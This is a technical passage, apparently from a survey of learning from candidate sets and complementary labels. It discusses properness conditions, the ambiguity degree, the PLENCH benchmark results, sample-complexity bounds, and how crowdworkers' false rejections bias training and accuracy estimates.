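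On CIFAR-10 with random candidate sets, DenseNet reached 78.5% accuracy with the risk-consistent method and 75.7% with the classifier-consistent one. It reached 73.6% with forward correction on separate rejections and 45.9% with the uncorrected unbiased estimator of Ishida and colleagues. When the researchers generated candidate sets that fit the uniform assumption poorly, the two new methods fell to 68.2% and 56.1%, respectively.

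The two methods are more similar than their derivations suggest. With cross-entropy and up-to-date weights, a training step on PRODEN's weighted loss is identical to a step on −log(P_S). In practice, PRODEN uses weights computed the last time the model saw the example, so the gap in accuracy must come from this delay or from other implementation details. The paper instead cites a tighter bound on the risk-consistent method's error, but comparing two upper bounds cannot show which method is more accurate.

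### Proper candidate sets

Real supervisors rarely leave behind uniformly random sets. Wu, Lv and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning with Proper Partial Labels*, replace the uniform assumption with a weaker one. Candidate sets are proper if

P(S | x, y) = C(x, S) for every answer y in S, and 0 for every other answer

Here C can be any function of the example and the set, as long as it doesn't depend on which candidate is right. A proper set therefore rules out the rejected answers but gives no hint about which of the others is correct. The learner only has to rescale the probabilities of the remaining candidates so that they add up to 1, and the risk becomes

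R(f) = E[sum of (p_j/P_S) × L_j over the candidates j in S]

The function C no longer appears in the formula, so nobody has to estimate it. The weights are the same as PRODEN's. The formula also applies when an example doesn't determine its answer, as when two patients have identical records but different diseases.

An overcautious doctor can violate the condition. Suppose she always recognises cancer when it is present but often cannot exclude it in patients with infections. She then gives the set "cancer or infection" only to patients with infections. A model that assigns the two equal probability would give each a weight of one half, when the correct weights are 0 for cancer and 1 for infection.

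Properness is weaker than the uniform assumption only when supervisors can reject several answers for one example. Suppose each example has exactly one rejection, and let c_k be the probability of rejecting answer k when another answer is right. Properness requires c_k to be the same whichever other answer that is. If answer j is right, the values of c_k for all the other answers add up to 1. This is true for every j, so leaving out any one value gives the same total, and all the values must be equal, as the uniform assumption requires.

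Wu and colleagues' proof doesn't guarantee that PRODEN will correct its early mistakes. The formula is unbiased when the weights come from the true probabilities, but in training they come from the model. If the model assigns probability 1 to a wrong candidate, that candidate gets all the weight and the loss is zero.

### The ambiguity degree

Whether the data can expose such mistakes depends on how often the same wrong answer accompanies the right one. Cour and colleagues' ambiguity degree measures this in the worst case:

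γ = the largest value of P(k is in S | x, y), over all examples x with right answer y and all wrong answers k

With five options, if one wrong answer is rejected uniformly at random, each wrong answer stays in the set with probability 3/4, so γ is 0.75. Rejecting three wrong answers at random reduces γ to 0.25.

The three specialists in the opening example did not rule out diagnoses at random. If they are the only ones in the hospital, the candidate set for every patient with an infection also includes autoimmune disease, so γ is 1. More data cannot help, because a classifier that swaps the two diagnoses never predicts an answer outside the set. These sets are still proper, because both diseases lead to the same set with probability 1. The unbiased formula is valid, but the data don't determine the probabilities it requires.

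If an immunologist also saw a random fifth of the patients, her "yes" or "no" would leave only the correct answer for each of them, and γ would fall to 0.8. A wrong prediction would then fall outside the candidate set at least 20% of the time, so the error rate would be at most five times the share of predictions outside their sets. In general, the error rate is at most that share divided by 1 − γ.

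Because γ is a maximum, one inseparable pair makes it 1. The data can still be useful, because if two of 100 diseases are inseparable, a classifier might learn the other 98.

### Unequal costs and the infimum loss

Cabannes and colleagues extend the idea of counting only the smallest loss to tasks where some errors cost more than others, and to outputs such as rankings. If ℓ(z, y) is the cost of predicting z when y is right, their infimum loss is

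L(z, S) = the smallest value of ℓ(z, y) over the candidates y in S

Averaging the loss over the candidates can give the wrong prediction when some errors are worse than others, even with plentiful data. Suppose mistaking cancer or heart disease for an infection has a loss of 10, and every other error has a loss of 1. A group of similar patients all have infections. Half of their candidate sets are "infection or cancer" and half are "infection or heart disease". The average loss is 5 for predicting infection and 0.75 for predicting cancer, so averaging favors cancer over infection. The infimum loss is 0 for infection and 0.5 for cancer, so minimizing it gives the correct prediction, infection.

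Cabannes and colleagues prove that minimising the infimum loss gives the same solution as training on ordinary labels if the sets that can occur for each example have exactly one answer in common and ordinary training would choose that answer. Lv and colleagues prove a similar result for classification with cross-entropy when γ is below 1 and each example determines its answer. Both results concern the exact minimum, which PRODEN only approximates.

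### PLENCH: the same test for everyone

By 2025 there were dozens of candidate-set algorithms, and published comparisons disagreed about which were best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, found two papers that ranked the same methods differently on the same datasets with the same networks. Most studies had also tuned their methods on examples with correct labels, which partial-label learning is supposed to do without. In a pilot experiment, many algorithms gained more from training on those examples than from being tuned on them.

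Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, PLENCH, to test 27 algorithms on 11 datasets under common rules. Each algorithm got 20 random settings per division of the data, and the benchmark compared several ways of choosing among the trained models:

- Covering rate is the share of validation predictions that fall inside their candidate sets.
- Approximated accuracy is the average probability the model gives to its own prediction, after rescaling among the candidates. A prediction outside the set counts as zero.
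- Oracle accuracy is the accuracy on correct labels, which the researchers may check only at the end of each training run.
- Oracle accuracy with early stopping also lets them pick the best moment within a run. Wang and colleagues suspect that most papers use this criterion.

If every wrong answer stays in the set with the same probability c, a model with accuracy A has an expected covering rate of A + c(1 − A). This rate rises with A, so the model with the highest expected covering rate is also the most accurate. Solving for A gives the same correction that Yin and colleagues apply to rejections, for which c is (K−2)/(K−1).

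To get more realistic data, Wang and colleagues asked ten crowdworkers to select every class that might be right for each CIFAR-10 training image. The "Aggregate" version merges all ten selections, which gives an average of 4.87 candidates per image and omits the right class for 0.13% of images. The "Vaguest" version keeps the largest selection by a single worker, which gives an average of 3.49 candidates and omits the right class for 17.56% of images. The table gives test accuracy for some of the methods, with models chosen by covering rate.

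| Method | Aggregate, ResNet | Aggregate, DenseNet | Vaguest, ResNet | Vaguest, DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRODEN | 86.0% | 80.9% | 75.0% | 72.7% |
| Whole-set loss, −log(P_S) | 80.7% | 78.3% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| Negative learning, separate rejections | 81.9% | 79.3% | 69.7% | 66.9% |
| Forward correction, separate rejections | 81.2% | 78.7% | 70.0% | 66.4% |
| Gradient ascent, separate rejections | 37.8% | 37.2% | 33.9% | 35.6% |
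| Averaging, generalised cross-entropy | 74.2% | 72.5% | 75.2% | 73.3% |
| ABLE | 85.9% | 81.4% | 75.5% | 71.7% |
| DIRK | 85.9% | 77.7% | 80.3% | 70.5% |
| PiCO+ | 60.1% | 57.1% | 61.6% | 62.5% |

On the Aggregate data, PRODEN (2020) was within half a point of the best method with both networks. ABLE (2022) and DIRK (2024) add contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar internal representations to images that seem to belong together. DIRK was clearly better than PRODEN in only one of the four columns, and with DenseNet it was worse on both versions of the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers had often underrated the early, simple algorithms, though none was best everywhere.

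The older methods for single rejections also performed well, except for gradient ascent. Negative learning scored about one point higher than the whole-set loss on the Aggregate data and about two points lower on the Vaguest. Splitting a set into separate rejections therefore seems to lose little accuracy with human candidate sets. On a small dataset of faces from *Lost*, PRODEN, forward correction and negative learning all reached 71 to 72%, while gradient ascent reached 19%.

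Averaging did much better by comparison on the Vaguest data, perhaps because it doesn't commit to a single candidate when all of them may be wrong. PiCO+ is designed for sets that omit the right answer, but it trailed PRODEN by 10 to 13 points on these data, even though the researchers gave it the rate of such omissions.

Covering rate was a practical way to choose models. For PRODEN with ResNet, accuracy was 0.1 points lower on the Aggregate data and 2 points lower on the Vaguest than with correct labels and early stopping. Approximated accuracy was less reliable. For forward correction with ResNet on the Vaguest data, the models chosen with it had an average accuracy of 43.1%, compared with 70.0% for those chosen with covering rate. A model's approximated accuracy rises when it is confident in a candidate, whether or not that candidate is right.

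These results come from fairly small datasets and standard networks trained from scratch. They support PRODEN as the default for candidate sets, but they don't show how the methods compare when training starts from a large pretrained model.

### Candidate sets that depend on the example

Most of the simulations above choose the wrong candidates without using the image, whereas people's mistakes depend on what the image shows. An annotator is more likely to mistake a Spitz, a fluffy dog with pointed ears, for a fox than to mistake a Corgi for one, as Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Instance Entanglement in Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning*. Wu and colleagues' condition allows candidate sets to depend on the example in this way. But a Spitz and an Arctic fox look alike and both have the set "dog or fox", so neither example helps the learner identify the other.

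Zhao and colleagues call two examples entangled if they belong to different classes, each has the other's right answer in its candidate set, and a pretrained network represents them as similar. In a standard version of CIFAR-10 with example-dependent candidate sets, they found 54,531 entangled pairs with a similarity of at least 0.90, involving 22,455 of the 50,000 training images. Existing methods became much less accurate on entangled images as the similarity increased, even though these images were in the training data.

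Contrastive learning can make the confusion worse, because it may treat the Spitz and the fox as members of one class and pull their representations together. Zhao and colleagues' method, CAD, makes a separate version of each image for every candidate label. The Spitz gets one version with more dog-like features and another with more fox-like features. The network then aligns versions made for the same label. CAD also penalises the model for giving a high probability to a rejected label, such as "fox" for a Corgi whose candidate set excludes "fox".

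The researchers create the versions with either InstructPix2Pix, an image-editing model that follows written instructions, or a technique that takes less compute and dims the parts of the image unrelated to the candidate. The editing model has already learned what dogs and foxes look like, so it adds information that the candidate sets lack. Such information is available for common animals, but probably not for questions that nobody can yet answer. Dimming doesn't require the editing model, but it depends on a network that can already find the relevant features of each class.

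## How many rejections are needed

The number of rejections needed depends on what they are used for. The simplest use is measuring the accuracy of one finished model. If there are K possible answers and the model's accuracy is A, 1 + (K−2)/A rejections give as precise an estimate as one ordinary label. In training, the learner has to compare many classifiers using the same data, and the number of rejections needed depends on whether one of them is perfect. With ten possible answers, the standard bounds require about 9 to 12 times as many rejections as ordinary labels if there is a perfect classifier, and 81 times as many if there isn't.

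### Choosing from a million classifiers

Suppose a learner has a list of M = 1,000,000 classifiers, and one of them is always right. A correct rejection never clashes with the perfect classifier, so the learner can discard every other classifier at its first clash. Under the uniform assumption, a rejection clashes with a classifier of error rate ε with probability ε/(K−1). The classifier therefore survives n rejections with probability at most e^(−nε/(K−1)). Adding this up over the whole list shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every survivor has an error rate below ε if

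n ≥ ((K−1)/ε) × ln(M/δ)

With ordinary labels the factor K−1 disappears, because each label exposes such a classifier with probability ε.

If no classifier is perfect, even the best one will sometimes clash. The learner then has to estimate every error rate and choose the lowest. If all the estimates are within ε/2 of the truth, the chosen classifier is at most ε worse than the best. Each rejection contributes K−1 to an estimate if it clashes and 0 if it doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only this range, gives

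n ≥ 2(K−1)² × ln(2M/δ)/ε²

The table shows both results when ε and δ are 5%. The last column uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance into account.

| Labels | One classifier is perfect | None is perfect (Hoeffding) | None is perfect (Bernstein) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 340 | 14,000 | 14,500 |
| Rejections, K = 4 | 1,000 | 126,000 | 113,000 |
| Rejections, K = 10 | 3,000 | 1.1 million | 450,000 |
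| Rejections, K = 100 | 33,000 | 137 million | 5.5 million |

A contribution of K−1 is large but rare. Even a classifier that is always wrong clashes with only one rejection in K−1 on average, so the variance is at most K−2. Hoeffding's formula squares K−1, so it greatly overstates the number of rejections needed when the list of answers is long.

### When no classifier is perfect

A linear model or a neural network offers infinitely many classifiers, so ln M is no longer a usable measure of how many there are. In their 2017 paper, Ishida and colleagues use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available scoring functions can match random plus and minus signs on n examples. For the loss that compares each class with the rest, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

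R(f̂) − R(f*) ≤ 4K(K−1) × λ × C_n + (K−1) × √(8 ln(2/δ)/n)

Here f̂ is the classifier with the lowest estimated risk, f* is the best one available, λ is the steepest slope of the two-class loss, and C_n is the Rademacher complexity. The risk is the expected value of this smooth loss, not the error rate.

The second term allows for an unlucky sample. With ordinary labels and the same loss, it would be √(8 ln(2/δ)/n), without the factor K−1. Matching that value with rejections takes (K−1)² times as much data, or 9 times for K = 4 and 81 times for K = 10. For linear models of limited size, C_n shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the whole bound shrinks at the same rate as with ordinary labels, but with a larger constant.

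*Bridging Ordinary-Label Learning and Complementary-Label Learning* (Katsura and Uchida, 2020) derives bounds for any number of remaining candidates. Going from one candidate (an ordinary label) to K−1 candidates (a single rejection) multiplies both terms of the bound by K−1. The paper also reports a sign error in the 2017 proof. Correcting it changes 4K(K−1) to 4K(K+1), or 360 to 440 for ten classes, but doesn't affect the second term.

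Bounds like these are far too loose to predict the error of a real classifier. Katsura and Uchida tested theirs on 10,000 handwritten digits with one rejection each. With their settings, the formula bounds the risk at about 220 above the minimum, although the difference can never exceed 2 for this loss. They measured a difference of about 0.01. Even for ordinary labels, the formula gives 24. Only the ratio between two such bounds is informative, and the amounts of data that learners actually need could have a different ratio.

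### When one classifier is perfect

Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, extend the argument about the list of a million to infinitely many classifiers and to candidate sets of any kind. Their learner picks a classifier whose predictions fall inside every candidate set in the training data. If the ambiguity degree γ is below 1, the chosen classifier has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ when

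n > (4/(θε)) × [d × (ln(4d) + 2 ln K + ln(1/(θε))) + ln(1/δ) + 1]

where θ = ln(2/(1+γ)).

The Natarajan dimension d replaces the length of the list. It is the size of the largest set of examples that can each be assigned two different answers so that, whichever of the two is chosen for each example, some available classifier gives all the chosen answers.

The proof bounds the chance that a bad classifier goes unnoticed:

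1. Imagine a second sample of n examples. A classifier with an error rate of at least ε will probably be wrong on at least nε/2 of them. It is therefore enough to bound the chance that some classifier makes that many errors on the second sample while staying inside every candidate set in the first.
2. Pair each training example with one from the second sample, and toss a coin to decide whether to swap them. Both samples come from the same source, so swapping changes none of the probabilities.
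3. Take a pair in which the classifier is wrong on one example. Half the time, the coin puts that example in the second sample, where the learner cannot see the error. Otherwise it lands in the training sample, where the error stays inside the candidate set with probability at most γ. The pair therefore escapes notice with probability at most (1+γ)/2. If the classifier is wrong on both examples, the probability is at most γ, which is smaller.
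4. There are at least nε/2 pairs with an error, so the classifier escapes with probability at most ((1+γ)/2)^(nε/2), which equals e^(−θnε/2).
5. On 2n examples, the available classifiers can produce at most (2n)^d × K^(2d) different sets of predictions. Multiplying by this number covers all of them, and solving for n gives the theorem.

With ordinary labels, γ is 0 and θ is ln 2, or about 0.693. With one uniform rejection per example, γ is (K−2)/(K−1) and θ is ln((2K−2)/(2K−3)). Ignoring logarithmic terms, the data requirement is 0.693/θ times that for ordinary labels.

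Liu and Dietterich prove a second bound, which scales with 1/η. For each imperfect classifier, the share of predictions outside the candidate set is divided by the error rate, and η is the smallest of these ratios. With one uniform rejection, the ratio is always 1/(K−1), so 1/η is K−1. The table compares both bounds with the bound that applies when no classifier is perfect.

| K | Ambiguity degree | First bound | Second bound | No perfect classifier |
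|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.667 | 3.8 | 3 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.889 | 12 | 9 | 81 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 137 | 99 | 9,801 |

The logarithmic terms make the penalty slightly larger. If d is 100, K is 10, ε is 10% and δ is 5%, the first theorem's bound is about 77,000 ordinary labels or 1.1 million rejections, a ratio of 14 instead of 12.

All three factors come from upper bounds, which guarantee that a certain amount of data is enough. A learner might succeed with less.

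### What no method can avoid

In the perfect case, the factor K−1 is necessary. Suppose the learner has narrowed the choice to two classifiers, one of them perfect, that disagree on a share ε of the examples. On one example where they disagree, the first answers "cancer" and the second "infection". The supervisor rejects the wrong one of these two answers with probability 1/(K−1). She rejects each of the other answers with the same probability whether cancer or infection is correct, so those rejections don't help the learner choose between the classifiers.

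If none of the n rejections is useful, the learner can only guess. The chance of this is (1 − ε/(K−1))^n. If ε is 5% and the learner may fail at most 5% of the time, it needs at least 45 ordinary labels, or at least 414 rejections when K is 10.

*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (van Rooyen and Williamson, 2015) gives a more general version of this argument for any transition matrix. It defines α as half the largest sum of absolute differences between the entries of any two rows. α is 1 for ordinary labels and 0 if all the rows are the same. Under the uniform assumption, any two rows differ in two places by 1/(K−1) each, so α is 1/(K−1).

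van Rooyen and Williamson (2018), in *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, then prove lower bounds on the risk with a classical technique called Le Cam's method, which asks how well any learner could tell two possible worlds apart. If the technique gives a lower bound for n ordinary labels, the same bound holds for n/α examples with corrupted labels. This is true whether or not one of the classifiers is perfect. By this measure, K−1 rejections are worth at most one ordinary label.

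When no classifier is perfect, a gap remains between this lower bound and the upper bounds. With ten answers (K = 10), the factor is 9 in the lower bound and 81 in the upper bounds. Van Rooyen and Williamson write that they don't know which of their two techniques causes the gap. Part of it may reflect a real difference between tasks, because the exchange rate for measuring a model also ranges from K−1, for a nearly perfect model, to (K−1)², for one that guesses at random.

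Their bounds also lead to rules for spending a labelling budget. By the lower bound, the best kind of label to buy is the one with the most α per unit of cost. With ten answers, a rejection is then worth buying if it costs less than a ninth as much as an ordinary label. The upper bound is stricter and requires the rejection to cost less than 1/81 as much. A yes/no question about a random answer is worth more than a rejection alone because it sometimes confirms the answer. Its α is 2/K, so by the first rule it can cost up to a fifth as much as an ordinary label.

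### When more data cannot help

While the coefficient α describes the two answers that rejections distinguish best, whether a learner can succeed at all depends on the two they distinguish worst. *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (Wang, Ning and Roth, 2020) expresses this requirement as a condition called separation. For each example, every possible answer leads to a probability distribution over what the supervisor might say. Separation requires the correct answer's distribution to differ by at least a fixed amount from that of any other answer the classifiers might give. The paper measures the difference by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the supervisor's behaviour is uncertain, the condition must hold for every behaviour considered possible.

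If separation holds and one of the available classifiers is perfect, the learner can reach any accuracy with enough data. If separation fails, learning becomes arbitrarily difficult in some cases. Wang and colleagues therefore call the condition sufficient and almost necessary.

Separation is a weaker condition than requiring the transition matrix to have an inverse. Suppose a medical test has two results and is positive for 10% of patients with one disease, 50% with a second and 90% with a third. The matrix has three rows and two columns, so it has no inverse. But if patients with similar records always have the same disease, the learner can identify it from their rate of positive results. This fails when the records don't determine the disease, because an equal mixture of patients with the first and third diseases also tests positive 50% of the time, the same rate as the second.

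Combining supervisors can destroy separation. Suppose one doctor always says "not an infection" for heart disease and "not neurological" for cancer, and a second doctor does the reverse. Each doctor's rejections alone distinguish the two diseases. But if each doctor sees half the patients with each disease and nobody records who saw whom, both diseases produce the two rejections equally often, so the combined rejections no longer distinguish them. Wang and colleagues show that if the source of each rejection is recorded, the combined data separate two answers whenever at least one source does.

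For candidate sets, Wang and colleagues use a simpler condition. The right answer must stay in the set more often than any particular wrong one, and the smallest difference between these probabilities determines how hard the task is. When the supervisor rejects one wrong answer chosen uniformly at random, the difference is 1/(K−1). The condition also covers supervisors who sometimes reject the right answer. Because it is so general, the guarantee is weaker, and the amount of data needed grows with (K−1)²/ε² even though a perfect classifier exists. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the classical theory for perfect classifiers gives a faster rate.

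Assumptions about the classifier can sometimes replace missing information. In an example from Liu and Dietterich, one wrong answer always accompanies the right one, so γ is 1. A learner can still succeed if none of the available classifiers confuses those two answers.

Feedback may also concern several examples at once, such as the sum of two handwritten digits. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) shows that this can be enough to learn the individual digits. The paper's general bound on the number of samples needed grows with 1/ε^m for groups of m examples, so learning from joint feedback can take a very large number of samples. The bound improves to 1/ε if changing the answer for one particular example in the group always changes the feedback, as it does with a sum.

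### Several rejections per example

If the supervisor rejects s random wrong answers for each example, a wrong prediction is among them with probability s/(K−1). When one classifier is perfect, learning therefore needs (K−1)/s times as many examples as it would with ordinary labels, down from K−1 times with a single rejection per example. When none is perfect, Feng and colleagues show that the complexity term in the error bound also scales with (K−1)/s, so keeping that term fixed takes ((K−1)/s)² times as many examples. The table shows what is needed to match one ordinary label when K is 10.

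| Rejections per example | Examples, one classifier perfect | Total rejections | Examples, none perfect | Total rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 9 | 20 | 41 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 9 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

When a perfect classifier exists, the total number of rejections needed is the same whether the supervisor spreads them over many examples or concentrates them on a few. Otherwise, the bound on the total is lower when they are concentrated, although the advantage may be smaller in practice because the squared factor is only an upper bound. Spreading also uses nine times as many examples, so it makes sense only when examples are easy to obtain.

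Katsura and Uchida varied the number of rejections per image but always used 10,000 training images in ten classes, so more rejections per image also meant more rejections in total. They trained small networks on the first three collections in the table and DenseNet on CIFAR-10.

| Data | 1 rejection | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 62.1% | 77.3% | 80.7% | 89.4% | 92.3% |
| Clothing images | 71.4% | 75.1% | 79.6% | 80.4% | 81.1% |
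| Kuzushiji-MNIST | 37.1% | 49.4% | 52.2% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 24.2% | 25.5% | 38.0% | 51.2% | 57.2% |

Accuracy rose with the number of rejections, as the theory predicts, but the size of the gain varied widely between datasets. With one rejection per image instead of nine, accuracy was ten points lower on clothing images and 33 points lower on CIFAR-10. The factors in the bounds depend only on K and s, so they cannot account for this difference. Some of the smaller gains may be noise, since accuracy on MNIST with one rejection had a standard deviation of 11 points over five runs.

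### Accuracy as the number of classes grows

In their 2017 paper, Ishida and colleagues tested linear classifiers on MNIST using 375 training images of each digit, with one rejection per image, so the training set grew with the number of classes. The last two columns of the table show how many ordinary labels the rejections would be worth under each of the two penalties.

| Digits | Training images | Accuracy | Images ÷ (K−1) | Images ÷ (K−1)² |
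|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,125 | 95.2% | 563 | 281 |
| 4 | 1,500 | 91.4% | 500 | 167 |
| 6 | 2,250 | 82.0% | 450 | 90 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 73.9% | 429 | 61 |
| 10 | 3,750 | 57.2% | 417 | 46 |

Accuracy fell by 38 points even though the training set more than tripled, and it would probably have fallen further if the set had stayed the same size. Part of the drop came from the harder task, since telling ten digits apart is harder than telling three apart with any kind of label. The test didn't include a comparison with ordinary labels, so it cannot show which penalty is closer to the truth.

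Ishida and colleagues did make that comparison in another experiment in the same paper, training very small neural networks on ordinary labels, on K−1 times as many rejections, and on both together. If K−1 rejections were worth one label, the first two results would be about equal.

| Data | Classes | Ordinary labels | Rejections | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveforms | 3 | 85.3% | 86.0% | 86.9% |
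| Pen-written digits 1–5 | 5 | 91.3% | 84.7% | 93.1% |
| Pen-written digits, all | 10 | 61.7% | 41.1% | 66.9% |
| Postal digits, all | 10 | 43.7% | 28.5% | 59.3% |
| Letters | 25 | 11.9% | 6.5% | 31.0% |

The results were about equal with three classes, but with ten classes the rejections were 15 to 21 points behind. This fits the theory for imperfect classifiers, since networks this small are very unlikely to be perfect. The training method may also have contributed, because Ishida and colleagues used their unbiased estimator, and later losses such as forward correction might need fewer rejections. Adding the rejections to the ordinary labels still improved accuracy in every row.

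The 100-class results of Mai and colleagues also suggest a penalty well above K−1. If the penalty were K−1, one uniform rejection for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images would be worth about 500 ordinary labels, so adding 500 ordinary labels would about double the information. But adding them raised accuracy about eightfold, far more than one would expect from doubling the information.

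## When supervisors reject the right answer or favour some rejections

The uniform assumption is that supervisors never reject the right answer and reject all the wrong answers equally often. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, collected rejections from people on a large scale and found that neither was true.

### What crowdworkers rejected

*CLImage* built four collections from photographs with known answers. Two use the CIFAR images, sorted into 10 or 20 classes, and two use 10 or 20 classes from Tiny ImageNet.

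For each image, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw four randomly drawn classes and picked any one that did not fit. Three workers labelled each image, each with a new draw of four classes, and a worker earned $0.03 for ten images. The last column of the table gives the error rate divided by the chance that the right class was among the four.

| Collection | Classes | False rejections | False rejections when the right class was listed |
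|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.93% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-20 | 20 | 2.80% | 14% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 classes | 10 | 5.19% | 13% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes | 20 | 3.21% | 16% |

The overall error rates look low mainly because the list usually left out the right class. When the list included it, workers wrongly rejected it 10 to 16% of the time, compared with 25% for random clicking. On CIFAR-10 they made 61% fewer errors than random clicking. In an earlier collection, workers who gave ordinary labels for the same images made 80% fewer errors than guessing, so by this measure people were better at answering than at rejecting. Specialists should do better than crowdworkers who earn a third of a cent per image, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

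Workers also rejected some labels more often than others. On CIFAR-10 they rejected "airplane" and "automobile" most often, and on Tiny ImageNet they rejected "pizza" and "torch" more often than less familiar classes such as "cardigan" and "alp". In the 20-class CIFAR collection they tended to reject short, concrete names such as "fish" and "people". Their choices also depended on the picture, as workers who saw a vehicle tended to rule out an animal.

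### Why accuracy fell

Wang and colleagues trained the same network on one human rejection per image and on one simulated uniform rejection per image. The table shows test accuracy for forward correction, which needs the transition matrix T. Two of the columns show results with the measured matrix, which the researchers calculated from the true labels of the training images. For the other two, they assumed a uniform matrix.

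| Collection | Simulated, measured matrix | Human, measured matrix | Simulated, uniform matrix | Human, uniform matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 61.3% | 38.1% | 64.2% | 34.8% |
| CIFAR-20 | 21.5% | 20.3% | 21.5% | 8.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 10 classes | 35.7% | 30.2% | 36.3% | 23.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 20 classes | 14.9% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

On CIFAR-10, human rejections cost forward correction 23 points of accuracy even with the measured matrix. The same network reached 82.8% with ordinary labels.

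To find the cause, the researchers changed one feature of the CIFAR data at a time:

1. They redrew every rejection from the measured matrix, so that the choice depended on the image's class but not on the image itself. Accuracy changed by at most 3.5 points with any of the nine methods they tried. Using one matrix for all images of a class therefore did little harm here.
2. They removed the false rejections a quarter at a time. Accuracy rose with each step and approached the level for simulated rejections.
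3. They added random false rejections to the uniform ones. As the error rate rose, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell along almost the same curve as with human rejections.

They conclude that false rejections are the main cause of the fall, and that the workers' preferences matter little, except that they make some methods overfit. The evidence for this is good on CIFAR-10. But the table suggests that preferences matter more with 20 classes, where knowing the matrix raised accuracy from 8.0% to 20.3%, almost as high as with simulated rejections.

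These comparisons used ordinary labels to choose the learning rate and when to stop training. Those labels would not be available if supervisors could only reject answers, so Wang and colleagues also chose among five learning rates using rejections alone, with Lin and Lin's two criteria (the estimated error rate and the fit to held-out rejections). With human rejections, accuracy fell by up to about 5 points even under the better of the two criteria. With simulated, error-free rejections on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of forward correction fell from 64.2% to 53.4%, perhaps because there was more accuracy to lose. Neither criterion was consistently better. Choosing among a few candidates with rejections is therefore riskier than Lin and Lin's results on handwritten digits suggested.

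### The effect on measured accuracy

Yin and colleagues assume in their accuracy estimator that specialists never reject the right answer. The calculation below, which is not from their paper, shows what happens if specialists sometimes do.

Suppose a share e of the rejections name the right answer, and this happens equally often whether the AI system is right or wrong. The other rejections name a random wrong answer. A right answer from the system then clashes with the rejection with probability e, and a wrong answer clashes with probability (1−e)/(K−1). If A is the system's accuracy, the clash rate is

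c = A × e + (1−A) × (1−e)/(K−1)

The estimator converts clashes into accuracy with the formula 1 − (K−1)c. Substituting the new clash rate gives

expected estimate = A + e(1 − KA)

The estimate is too low for any system that does better than guessing, because the formula counts each clash as K−1 errors. One false rejection of a right answer therefore cancels K−1 successes. The table shows the expected estimate for a system whose true accuracy is 90%.

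| Share of false rejections | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 89% | 81% |
| 1% | 87% | 82% | 1% |
| 3.9% | 80% | 59% | −257% |

With ten possible answers and supervisors who err as often as the crowdworkers did on CIFAR-10, a system that is right 90% of the time would appear to be right 59% of the time. With 100 possible answers, an error rate of 1% is enough to make the accuracy estimate useless.

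Solving for A gives the correction

A = (estimate − e)/(1 − Ke)

The denominator reaches zero when e = 1/K, which is the error rate of a supervisor who rejects answers at random. Every system then has an expected estimate of 1/K, so nothing can recover its accuracy. Above that rate, the supervisor rejects the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, so better systems get lower scores.

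When the error rate e is below 1/K and errors are equally common for all systems, the ranking of the systems stays the same, but the measured differences between them are multiplied by 1 − Ke. With K = 10 and e = 3.9%, a real gap of 10 points is measured as 6.1 points. An automated search guided by rejections could still find the better system, but it would need about 2.7 times as many rejections for the same precision.

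The correction needs a very accurate value of e. If the true rate is 3.9% but the supervisor believes it is 3%, the corrected accuracy is 80% instead of 90%. Measuring e on 500 questions with known answers gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, which becomes about 11 points in the corrected accuracy. The same 500 questions could measure the system's accuracy directly with a standard error of 1.3 points. That is a better use of them, unless the accuracy of interest is on different questions and e is the same on both sets.

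In practice, supervisors' errors are also unlikely to be independent of the system's. If both tend to make errors on the same questions, fewer of the false rejections fall on questions the system got right. In the example, the expected estimate could be as high as 94% if every false rejection fell on a question the system got wrong, and as low as 55% if every one fell on a question it got right. In general, it lies between A − (K−1)e and A + e, assuming only that the correct rejections remain random.

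### Why single random questions do better

When the questioner draws one answer at random and asks only about that one, the right answer comes up just once in K queries. Suppose the specialist wrongly says "no" to it with probability m and always says "no" to wrong answers. Out of K queries, on average, K−1 produce correct rejections and m produce false ones, so

e = m/(K−1+m)

If a specialist wrongly denies 10% of right answers, then only 1.1% of the rejections are false when there are K = 10 possible answers, and 0.1% when K is 100. This share, e, reaches 1/K only if the rate of wrong denials, m, is 1, meaning the specialist never confirms anything. A system with 90% accuracy would appear 81 or 82% accurate whether there are 4, 10 or 100 answers. Errors are more common with lists of four, because the right answer has four chances to appear.

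The number of confirmations can expose such errors without an answer key. It also gives an estimate of m, calculated as 1 minus K times the share of "yes" replies. When m is small, the estimate's standard error after n queries is about √((K−1)/n). A standard error of 2 percentage points therefore takes about 22,500 queries with ten answers and about 7,500 with four.

This only works if specialists rarely confirm a wrong answer. With ten possible answers, confirming 1% of the wrong ones adds enough confirmations to hide the rejection of 9% of right ones. A gap between the system's accuracy on the confirmed answers and its accuracy estimated from rejections would be a second warning sign.

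### The effect on training

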